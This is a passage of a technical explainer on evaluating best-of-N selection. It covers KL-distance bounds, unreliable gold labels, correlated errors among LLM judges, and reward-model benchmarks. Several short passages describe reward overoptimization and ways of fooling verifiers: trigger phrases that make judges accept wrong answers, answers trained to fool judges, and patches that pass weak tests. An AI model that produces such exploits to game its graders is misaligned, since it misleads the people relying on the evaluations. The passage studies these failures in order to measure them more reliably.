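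At a given KL distance, reinforcement learning had usually gained less than best-of-N, and its gold reward started to fall at a larger KL distance. Lambert reads the published curves as having the same shape, with reinforcement learning using about ten times the KL. Best-of-N stays close to the original generator, and its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of N. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

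OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. A general safety limit of 10 nats would allow best-of-N with 60,000 samples, which could be far past the point where true quality peaks for best-of-N.

### When the formula gives the wrong KL distance

The formula assumes that every answer has its own score and that no answer is likely to appear twice in the pool. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL distance for generators with a finite set of possible answers. The paper's simplest example is a generator with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^N. Even if it always returned the better answer, that answer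 would be only twice as likely as before, so the KL distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps rising as N grows.

The KL distance cannot exceed log(1/ε), where ε is the generator's probability of writing its top-scoring answer. The formula is accurate when samples rarely repeat. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. At N = 100, a δ of 5 in a million keeps the error below 0.1 nats. Long solutions and essays can meet this condition, but short answers often do not. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for the capital of France, the formula's estimate was well above the true KL distance at around 20 samples.

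They proposed an estimate that uses the generator's probability ε of writing the answer that won:

(1 − ε)^N · [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε].

Averaged over many runs, the estimate followed the true KL distance closely in the researchers' examples. For the generator with two answers at N = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. Single runs can vary a lot when a rare answer sometimes wins. The researchers conjecture that the average never falls below the true KL distance. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but the researchers have no proof.

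Mroueh extended the upper bound to verifiers that give several answers the same score. Theorists now use the formula as a bound, as in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026).

The formula does not work for a pass-or-fail verifier with abstention. If the verifier accepts a share s of the generator's answers, each accepted answer becomes 1/s times as likely, so the KL distance of the returned answers is log(1/s) at every N. In the earlier example where 5% of samples were correct, the verifier accepted 6.4% of all samples, so the KL distance is 2.75 nats. The formula would give 1.40 nats at N = 10 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

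If such a system keeps sampling until a sample passes, evaluators can estimate log(1/s) from the number of attempts alone. For a run of M attempts, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or 0 if the first attempt passes. Beirami and colleagues proved that the average of this estimate is exactly the KL distance.

Random variation in a judge's scores also makes the formula overestimate the KL distance. In the extreme case, a judge scores every answer at random. The winner is then an ordinary sample from the generator, so the true KL distance is 0, but the formula gives 5.91 nats at N = 1,000.

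### What the KL distance leaves out

Even where the formula is exact, it depends only on N. It gives the same value for a generator whose 1,000 solutions use many different methods as for one that rewords a single method 1,000 times. It also gives the same value for a good verifier as for one that ranks answers by an arbitrary fixed rule, such as a checksum of the text. At N = 1,000, both verifiers shift the distribution by 5.91 nats, but selecting by checksum leaves accuracy unchanged.

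The KL distance also doesn't measure how many errors the verifier makes at the top of its ranking. It is the same for the hypothetical verifier that overrates one answer in 1,000 as for one that overrates one in a million. Telling them apart requires gold labels for highly ranked answers.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as it moves away from the original. If the reward model's errors have light tails, meaning very large errors are extremely rare, weakening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true quality than the original model. The reward models they tested had errors consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed result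 is mainly a warning about future rewards.

Replacing KL with another divergence doesn't help. Mroueh derived similar bounds for several other divergences, and they also depend only on N. The chi-squared divergence, for example, is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is close to N/2 at large N. A plot against this bound would look almost the same as a plot against N.

Two methods can also change a model in different ways at the same KL distance, which makes them harder to compare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) summarises theoretical results showing that, for bounded scores and under some further conditions, best-of-N approaches the distribution with the highest average score for its KL distance as N grows. In practice, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), best-of-N often has a higher win rate than KL-regularized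 reinforcement learning at the same KL distance, where win rate is the share of comparisons that a method's answers win against the original model's.

Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own KL axis. Training can increase the KL distance without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance. They therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Their tests of a KL penalty support this advice, since adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL distance without measurably improving the gold score, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

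### Which axis to use

For a system that uses best-of-N, plotting accuracy against N is the best default. Developers choose N, which determines how much compute they use, and readers can see where accuracy peaks and then drops without converting units. For continuous scores with few repeated answers, the usual logarithmic N axis contains the same information as a KL axis.

KL is useful for comparing measurements with theory or for fitting a law such as Gao and colleagues', in which the early part of the curve is nearly straight when plotted against the square root of KL. It works best for comparing verifiers under the same method. Evaluators should state whether they calculated KL from the formula or estimated it, and should also report N, because readers cannot recover N from an estimated KL.

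The verifier's own average score is a better horizontal axis than KL distance for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, because both methods try to raise it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods' curves were much more alike on this axis, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but later reached a higher peak. Reward models use different scales, so evaluators have to convert the scores to a common one before comparing verifiers this way. If the judge is noisy, they also need to score the winning samples again.

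## Choosing the gold labels

An accuracy curve is only as reliable as its gold labels. The labels should be more accurate than the verifier being tested, and they should be wrong on different candidates. The second condition is easier to overlook, and it matters more as N grows because selection increasingly favors wrong answers that the verifier overrates. If those answers are also mislabeled as correct, they count as successes.

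### How shared errors hide a decline

Suppose a gold label accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong answers in a random sample. At N = 256, only 30% of the answers the verifier selects are correct. The wrong answers it selects are unusually convincing, and the gold label accepts 40% of them. Measured accuracy is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%, almost twice the true figure. If the label accepted only 10% of them, as in the random sample, measured accuracy would be 37%.

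A falling curve can look flat if the label's false acceptances increase with N, as in this invented example.

| N | True accuracy | Wrong winners that the label accepts | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 10% | 58% |
| 16 | 50% | 16% | 58% |
| 64 | 42% | 28% | 58% |
| 256 | 30% | 40% | 58% |

Errors that occur at the same rate for every N do much less damage. Let A be the true accuracy of the winners, f the share of wrong winners that the label accepts, and r the share of correct winners that it rejects. Measured accuracy is then

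f + (1 − f − r)A.

If f and r are constant, the measured curve for a prompt peaks at the same N as the true curve, and only the size of the drop changes. With f = 10% and r = 5%, a 20-point drop appears as 17 points. The chance of a label error should therefore not depend on how highly the verifier ranks an answer, both among the correct answers to a prompt and, separately, among the wrong ones. An average over prompts can shift a little more, because labels may be less reliable on some prompts than on others.

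False rejections can also distort the curve. Suppose the gold labels mark 20% of correct answers as wrong at N = 1 because of their formatting. If the verifier gives higher scores to neatly formatted answers, the labels might reject only 5% of the correct answers it selects at large N. Measured accuracy would then rise from 48% to 57% even though true accuracy stayed at 60%.

A label that is very accurate on random answers can still fail at large N. A bound similar to Iyengar's, which limits the damage from a verifier's false positives, applies to the label's errors. If g is the share of all the generator's answers that are wrong but accepted by the label, these answers can inflate measured accuracy by at most Ng. Keeping this bound below 2 points at N = 1,000 requires g to be below 1 in 50,000. Confirming that on random answers would take about 150,000 expert verdicts without a single such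 error, so evaluators have to check the label on the answers the verifier selects instead.

### Six sources of gold labels

The limits on N in this table are rough judgments, not measured values.

| Gold label | Cost | Wrong answers that selection could exploit | N it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Computing time | Answers with features that both models overrate, such as length | Any N in a simulation, but real quality needs human checks |
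| Matching the final answer | Very low if a reference exists | Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning | Thousands, if only the answer matters |
| Extended test suite | High to write, low to run | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | Thousands, if engineers have audited the tests |
| Machine-checked proof | High to formalise, low to check | Proofs of a statement that differs from the problem | Any N, if experts have checked the statement |
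| Language-model judge | Low | Polished errors and phrases that trigger approval | Small N, unless experts check the winners |
| Human experts | High | Subtle errors in long, persuasive answers | Large N, if they grade only a sample of the winners |

Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model to provide the gold labels, which let them study pools of up to 60,000 answers. The gold model defines quality in this kind of experiment, so the results show how far the verifier departs from that model, but not whether people would agree with either. If both models were trained on similar human preferences, they may both overrate the same long or confident answers.

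### Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

Programs that match final answers rarely accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. On mathematics, rule-based matchers had a precision of at least 99% but recognised only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they recognised 35% to 58%. Most of these errors come from notation and software settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used matching software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The audit also found a matcher that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

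Matching the final answer cannot detect faulty reasoning. One problem asks for the second term in the continued fraction of the cube root of 2. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct correctly reduced this to finding the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It then gave the sum as 3.31758, when it is about 3.847. Both numbers round down to 3, so the final answer matched the reference.

This example comes from *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of how solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning affect accuracy as the number of samples grows. The researchers generated up to 256 solutions per problem with Llama and Qwen models and selected among them with reward models. Human annotators then checked the selected solutions step by step. They marked a solution as flawed if it skipped essential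 steps or contained a logical, arithmetic or conceptual error, but were allowed to ignore minor slips. One flawed solution by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described seven steps without carrying out any calculations, then stated the correct answer.

Accuracy generally rose with N under both matching and human review, but it stayed higher under matching. Matching therefore overstated the system's accuracy but did not hide a decline. A larger share of matching answers were flawed on harder benchmarks. On AIME, a set of competition problems, this share was also larger for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than for a specialised Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because the Llama model made more reasoning jumps and logical errors.

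Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning inflated coverage more than best-of-N accuracy, because a single lucky guess is enough for coverage. The gap between the two was smaller under human grading, so part of the gap measured by answer matching comes from lucky answers that a good verifier should reject. The study did not test models that reason at length before answering, and its AIME set had only 90 problems.

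The difference can also change a comparison between generators. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of more than 5,000 proofs that language models wrote and people checked. On problems that also have a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a correct proof was required, while o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, lost almost 30%. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whether users need only the right answer or also a valid argument for it.

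### Tests that reject correct work

Larger test suites, such as those Stroebl and colleagues used as gold labels, catch wrong programs that the original tests miss, but they also reject some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones. The inspection found that only about half of these programs were wrong. An evaluator who trusted the extended tests would therefore overcount the original tests' false positives.

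Software repair tasks are harder to test because a bug can have many valid fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions for 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. For 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not ask for. For 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a working fix without it fails. Because the audit selected tasks that models often failed, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up about a sixth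 of it.

Tests like these can make a good verifier look bad. Among 1,000 patches, one may happen to use the required function name. The task then counts as solved when coverage is computed, but a verifier given only the description has no basis for ranking that patch above other working ones. The measured gap between selected accuracy and coverage grows because of the label, even if the verifier makes no mistake.

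Training data can make the problem worse. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce an original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's release notes. A verifier that has memorised the original fixes might favour similar patches, and its score under strict tests would then overstate how well it judges patches.

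OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 as broken. A separate review, with five engineers for each task, classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

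Some tests in SWE-bench Pro rejected correct work, while others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, insufficient testing was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Insufficient testing is the more dangerous fault at large N, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain an incomplete fix that both the verifier and the tests accept. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. That attack searched for gaps in the tests, so ordinary selection may find fewer.

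Auditing the tasks before an experiment avoids both faults. Evaluators should inspect some passing patches as well as some failing ones, since reviewing only failures will not find incomplete fixes.

### Machine-checked proofs

Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, is unlikely to accept an invalid proof. But it checks the proof against a formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. The statement might omit a condition or be true for a trivial reason. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that were impossible to prove. The auditors confirmed 398 by machine.

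If a language model translates each answer into a formal statement, selection could favour answers whose translations are wrong but easy to prove. One system that translated answers before proving them had a precision of 84.5%. It is safer for an expert to write or check one statement per problem before sampling, so that every candidate has to meet the same standard. This takes too much work for many problems, and it is impossible for tasks without a formal definition of success.

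### Language-model judges and correlated errors

Judges often accept wrong answers, which is the most dangerous kind of error at large N. On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% for a language-model verifier. A rule-based matcher on the same benchmark had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%. Another model-based verifier, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, was stricter in one test, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to reject than wrong answers selected from many samples.

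Judges can also respond to text that has nothing to do with quality. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols and generic opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. These are older models, and current judges may resist the same tricks.

A stronger judge is a safe source of gold labels only if it doesn't share the verifier's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same items by asking them which of two responses was better and comparing their verdicts with trusted labels. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent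 judges would.

This correlation can produce shared errors that hide a decline. If the verifier and the judge that supplies the gold labels each err on 8% of items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the gold labels are wrong on about 60% of the items that the verifier gets wrong. Choosing a judge from another company hardly helps. Among the six frontier models in the study, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models.

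Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open models, at 0.07. On average, the frontier models erred on 11% of the 400 pairs, and the five small models, tested with the same type of prompt, erred on 34%. These figures imply that a frontier judge would err on about 14% of the items that a small judge gets wrong, only slightly more than its overall rate. A frontier judge could therefore provide reasonable gold labels for testing a small verifier, but poor ones for testing another frontier judge. However, these results come from fixed pairs of responses, and shared errors may be more common among the top answers in a large pool.

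Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those items, even a unanimous panel would give the wrong gold label.

High agreement with people on average scores can also be misleading. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic proof grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. Their average grades correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends that people check individual grades. A best-of-N test depends on the grades of the selected solutions, and a grader can rank 14 models correctly while misgrading the rare solutions that are selected from a large number of samples.

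Judges produce better gold labels when they have information that the verifier lacks, such as a reference solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that grading accuracy depended on having a marking scheme for each problem, using a strong underlying model and combining several gradings. When the resulting grader had to pick the best of several proofs, its choices were close to those of a perfect selector. The tests covered only olympiad-style proofs.

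A judge that works now may need to be checked again when the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models against judge models. When the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, the trained model produced answers that also fooled the separate gold judge. Training led to these answers, but best-of-N could select similar ones if the generator already writes them occasionally.

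### Human experts find more false positives

The relabelling experiment by Rao and colleagues, in which experts found more flawed answers on problems that took more attempts, also shows how much a judge can miss. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and a program accepted those whose final answers matched the references. Three mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted answers from each group of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

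| Grader | Flawed among accepted answers, 2 attempts | 3 to 4 attempts | 5 to 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

All three rows show the same trend, but it is much milder in the judges' grades than in the experts'. The share of accepted answers that were sound fell from 72% to 51% by the experts' grades, but only from 93% to 87% by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's. Even if every answer a judge flagged was truly flawed, the DeepSeek model missed about half of the flawed answers and the Qwen model missed about three-quarters.

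With 100 answers per group, each expert percentage has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so the gap between experts and judges is clearer than the size of the trend. Only one expert graded each answer, so the results do not show how often experts would have disagreed. Some of the gap between experts and judges may also come from how strictly the experts treated skipped steps.

Experts make mistakes too. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), which summarises results from *The Open Proof Corpus*, reports an accuracy of 90.4% for human graders and 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The corpus paper reports 90.8% for GPT-5, about the same as people. GPT-5 and an expert are still not interchangeable as sources of gold labels, because GPT-5 may share more errors with a verifier that is also a language model. People can share errors with a verifier as well. If a reward model was trained on quick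 human ratings that favoured confident answers, new raters who work just as quickly may approve the same answers. Experts are more independent of such a verifier if they have a reference solution and enough time to check each step, and if they don't see N or the verifier's score.

### Getting reliable labels at low cost

Evaluators need to label only the winners, meaning the answers the verifier scores highest. Suppose they draw 1,024 answers per prompt in a fixed random order and record the winner among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. The winner changes at each doubling with probability one half, so each prompt has six different winners on average across the 11 pool sizes. For 500 prompts, that means about 3,000 labels instead of 512,000. Averaging over many possible draws would give a less noisy estimate but require more labels.

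To use more of a stored pool, evaluators can sample most heavily from the top ranks, as in the earlier scheme of rank bands, then reweight the results. Let w_j be the probability that the answer at rank j wins at a given N, and let π_j be the probability that evaluators chose to label it. With c_j = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is

Σ w_j c_j / π_j, summed over the labelled answers.

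If evaluators label a random half of a band, each label in it counts double. Every answer that could win needs some chance of receiving a label, or the estimate will be biased.

Cheap and expert labels can also be combined. The cheap source labels every winner at a given N, and experts grade a random subset of them. Evaluators then compute accuracy from the cheap labels and add the average difference (expert minus cheap) in the subset. Suppose the cheap source marks 58% of 500 winners as correct. In a random subset of 100, it marks 58 as correct, but experts mark only 30. The corrected estimate is 58% − 28% = 30%. If the experts are right, this method is unbiased no matter what errors the cheap source makes.

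The non-expert label saves expert work only if it usually agrees with the expert label. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, barely below the 4.6 points from the 100 expert labels alone. If the non-expert label instead wrongly accepted 5% of the winners and made no other errors, the standard error would fall to about 2.8 points.

Checking for shared errors takes fewer labels than measuring accuracy precisely. If experts grade 100 winners at N = 1 and another 100 at N = 256, a rise in the label's false acceptance rate from 10% to 40% will usually be obvious. When no source of labels is clearly correct, evaluators can compare two that work differently, such as a test suite and a human reviewer. If they disagree more often as N grows, at least one is becoming less reliable. Steady agreement is weaker evidence, because both may accept the same wrong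 answers. Evaluators should also count several judges' votes on one answer as a single observation. Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test based on whole items did not.

If evaluators know the label's error rates f and r, they can correct the measured accuracy m by solving the earlier formula for the true accuracy:

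A = (m − f) / (1 − f − r).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent form of this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating both rates on a set of trusted labels.

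The correction fails if the trusted labels come from a different set of answers than the one being measured. In the opening example, the label accepts every correct answer and rejects 90% of wrong answers in a random sample. Correcting with those rates turns the measured 58% into 53%, still 23 points too high. Among wrong answers selected at N = 256, the label rejects only 60%, and correcting with that rate gives the true 30%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about the same problem when researchers compare models using one shared set of error rates.

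The denominator, 1 − f − r, also determines how much the correction magnifies noise. For the MATH-500 verifier with false positive and false negative rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, the denominator is about 0.5, so an error of one point in measured accuracy becomes about two points after correction. Evaluators should therefore estimate the error rates from winners at each N and include the uncertainty in those rates when they report the corrected curve.

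## Reward-model benchmarks and tests under real selection

Labelling the winners from large pools takes a lot of work, so developers often judge a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and answers that people or programs have already marked as better or worse. RewardBench, the most widely used one, pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer for each prompt. The score is the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher.

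Newer benchmarks such as RewardMATH, a 2024 set of mathematics problems, include more answers per prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with language models. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so a reward model that scores at random gets 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench. In one group of items, the prompt includes an extra instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one of the four answers obeys it.

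In a test under selection, the generator in use writes many candidates, the verifier picks the one it ranks highest, and a gold label shows whether that candidate is correct.

| | Benchmark item | Test under selection |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | People or a mix of models | The generator in use |
| Answers per prompt | Usually 2 to 10 | Tens to thousands |
| Right answers per prompt | Fixed, usually one | Any number, including none |
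| What counts | Whether preferred answers outscore rejected ones | Whether the verifier's top choice is right |
| Number of competitors | Fixed | Varies, so accuracy can be plotted against N |

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark, has features of both reward-model benchmarks and tests under real selection. For five tasks with checkable answers, it includes 32 answers per prompt from four generators. Researchers can compare pairs of these answers or compute accuracy curves up to N = 32, as Gui and colleagues did for their 65 combinations of reward model and task.

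### The argument against relying on benchmark scores

The argument that a high score does not show robustness at large N has four steps:

1. The answers in a benchmark differ from those that the generator in use would write.
2. Only a few answers compete in each item, so a rare wrong answer that the verifier overrates seldom appears.
3. The score gives every comparison the same weight, while selection depends on the top of the ranking.
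4. Verifiers with the same score can therefore respond differently as N grows.

The evidence for the first and third steps is mixed. The second is mostly arithmetic, and experiments support the fourth.

### Where the answers come from

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of answers affects a benchmark. They used 14 open reward models and two generators, which wrote 1,024 answers to each MATH-500 problem. To measure overoptimization, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to one curve for the gold standard and one for the reward model under test. Their measure, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. A γ of 0 means the reward model matches the gold standard.

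They then built 16 benchmark designs from the same problems and calculated how well each design's scores predicted γ across the 14 reward models. For seven of the designs, the table gives r², the share of variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores explains. The gold standard is whether the final answer is correct.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
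|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | 1 from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
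| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design that RewardBench uses for mathematics, and its scores predict almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because they skip steps that people do in their heads, while the rewritten ones averaged 407. The unaligned GPT-4 tended to write long solutions. A reward model can therefore do well or badly on these items because it favors short or long solutions, which reveals little about how it ranks 1,024 solutions from the same generator.

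This result supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that the answers have to come from the generator in use. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of the training labels flipped at random. They used each model as the gold standard for the other nine, which served as verifiers, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the verifier's accuracy on RewardBench and then ran best-of-1,280 on the benchmark's 2,733 distinct prompts.

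The researchers measured the share of the attainable gain that a verifier achieved, which is the improvement in gold score when the verifier selects divided by the improvement when the gold model selects. Accuracy on the original RewardBench answers had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share. The correlation was 0.64 when they replaced those answers with new ones from the generator in use, and 0.68 to 0.70 when they used answers from three other models.

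So matching the generator did not help in this experiment. However, the new answers were ordinary samples, not ones picked from 1,280 candidates for their high verifier scores. The experiment shows that typical answers from one model are about as informative as typical answers from another. It doesn't test whether benchmarks contain enough of the unusual answers that a verifier selects at large N.

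Mixing answers from several models can also require comparisons between generators, which never arise in best-of-N with a single generator. Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight models to 977 prompts and found that reward models rank the output of the model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do. This preference can decide which answer ranks first in a mixed item, but with a single generator it has no effect on which answer wins if it raises all the answers' scores by the same amount.

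### How many answers compete

Benchmark items with few answers tend to miss rare verifier errors. Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time and the invented verifier overrates one candidate in 1,000, or about one wrong answer in 800. On a benchmark built from the same generator's answers, this verifier would score 99.9% with one rejected answer per item, 99.6% with three and 98.9% with nine. It would make about seven errors on a benchmark the size of RewardBench 2 with three wrong answers per item. When it selects from N = 1,000 samples, its accuracy is 37%.

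Adding more rejected answers still makes a benchmark more informative. In Kim and colleagues' table, going from one rejected answer to three raised r² from 0.82 to 0.92 for the first generator, and going to nine raised it only to 0.94. The rejected answers also need to differ in more than style. Three style variants of the same wrong answer, which test the verifier on only one mistake, predicted far less than a single answer from a random model.

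Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit. When they raised the number of answers per prompt from two to five, the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-1,280 results rose from 0.64 to 0.66. Scoring the verifier by its choice among the five, a small test under selection, gave 0.67. These differences are within the variation between their repeated samples. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

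The two studies compared different kinds of reward models, which may explain part of the contrast. Wen and colleagues' ten models differed only in how much random noise their training labels contained, so testing them on pairs of answers could already reveal much of the difference between them. Kim and colleagues compared models from different developers, with different designs and training data.

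### All comparisons or only the winner

The third step of the argument fails if a verifier's errors are regular enough. Wen and colleagues considered the earlier example in which gold scores and independent errors both follow bell curves, so true quality never falls. In that case, pairwise accuracy determines how selection behaves at every N. They computed the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form. A verifier that orders a share a of random pairs correctly achieves

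sin(π(a − ½))

of the attainable gain, whatever the value of N. An accuracy of 75% gives 71% of the attainable gain, and 90% gives 95%. Under these assumptions, a benchmark with representative answers would be all that a developer needs.

Real errors may not follow this pattern. When Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the measured results, some pairs lay far from the predicted curve. They suggest that these verifiers also had other kinds of errors, which selection can exploit.

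Kim and colleagues compared two ways of scoring an item with several answers. Strict scoring gives credit only if every preferred answer outscores every rejected one, which is closer to testing whether a wrong answer would win. The other method averages over all pairs. For the first generator, with one preferred answer and nine rejected ones, strict scoring had an r² of 0.94 with γ and averaging had 0.85. With three of each, the figures were 0.94 and 0.89. Strict scoring also tracked best-of-N results closely. Averaging worked better for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, perhaps because PPO uses the reward model's scores on all answers during training, while best-of-N selection uses only the top answer.

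These figures are imprecise because they come from only 14 reward models. A measured r² of 0.94 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.83 to 0.98, so the order of the best designs is uncertain, but the gap between them and the RewardBench design is much too large to be chance.

Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, the most predictive sets compared middling answers with poor ones, which goes against the idea that benchmarks should concentrate on the best answers. They reason that best-of-N moves the output less far than training does, so agreement on middling answers matters more. But best-of-N picks the answer that the verifier ranks first, and that can be a terrible answer from the bottom of the gold-score ranking.

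### Equal scores, different curves

Wen and colleagues also plotted the gold score against the strength of selection for verifiers with similar accuracy. When the gold standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score barely declined up to N = 1,280. It declined noticeably for nearly every verifier when the gold standard was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped. Accuracy alone therefore did not determine whether the gold score fell as selection grew stronger.

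This result has limited generality because all ten reward models share a base model and most of their training data, and the two plots differ in the gold standard as well as in the verifiers. The experiment shows that accuracy doesn't determine the curve, but it doesn't measure how often two unrelated reward models with equal scores produce different curves.

Gui and colleagues produced the same effect in simulations where they controlled the verifier's errors. True quality was spread evenly over a fixed range, and the verifier's noise was larger for worse answers. As the overall correlation between score and quality rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the best N rose from 4 to 6, then 12, then 32, and the drop in quality by N = 512 shrank from 1.94 to 0.60 standard deviations. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality did not decline by N = 512. The theory still predicts that all of these verifiers eventually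 select the worst answers available, because extreme scores come mostly from the answers with the most noise.

The verifier with a correlation of 0.8 is the one described earlier that ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. That respectable score does not distinguish it from a verifier with even noise, whose accuracy would keep improving with more samples.

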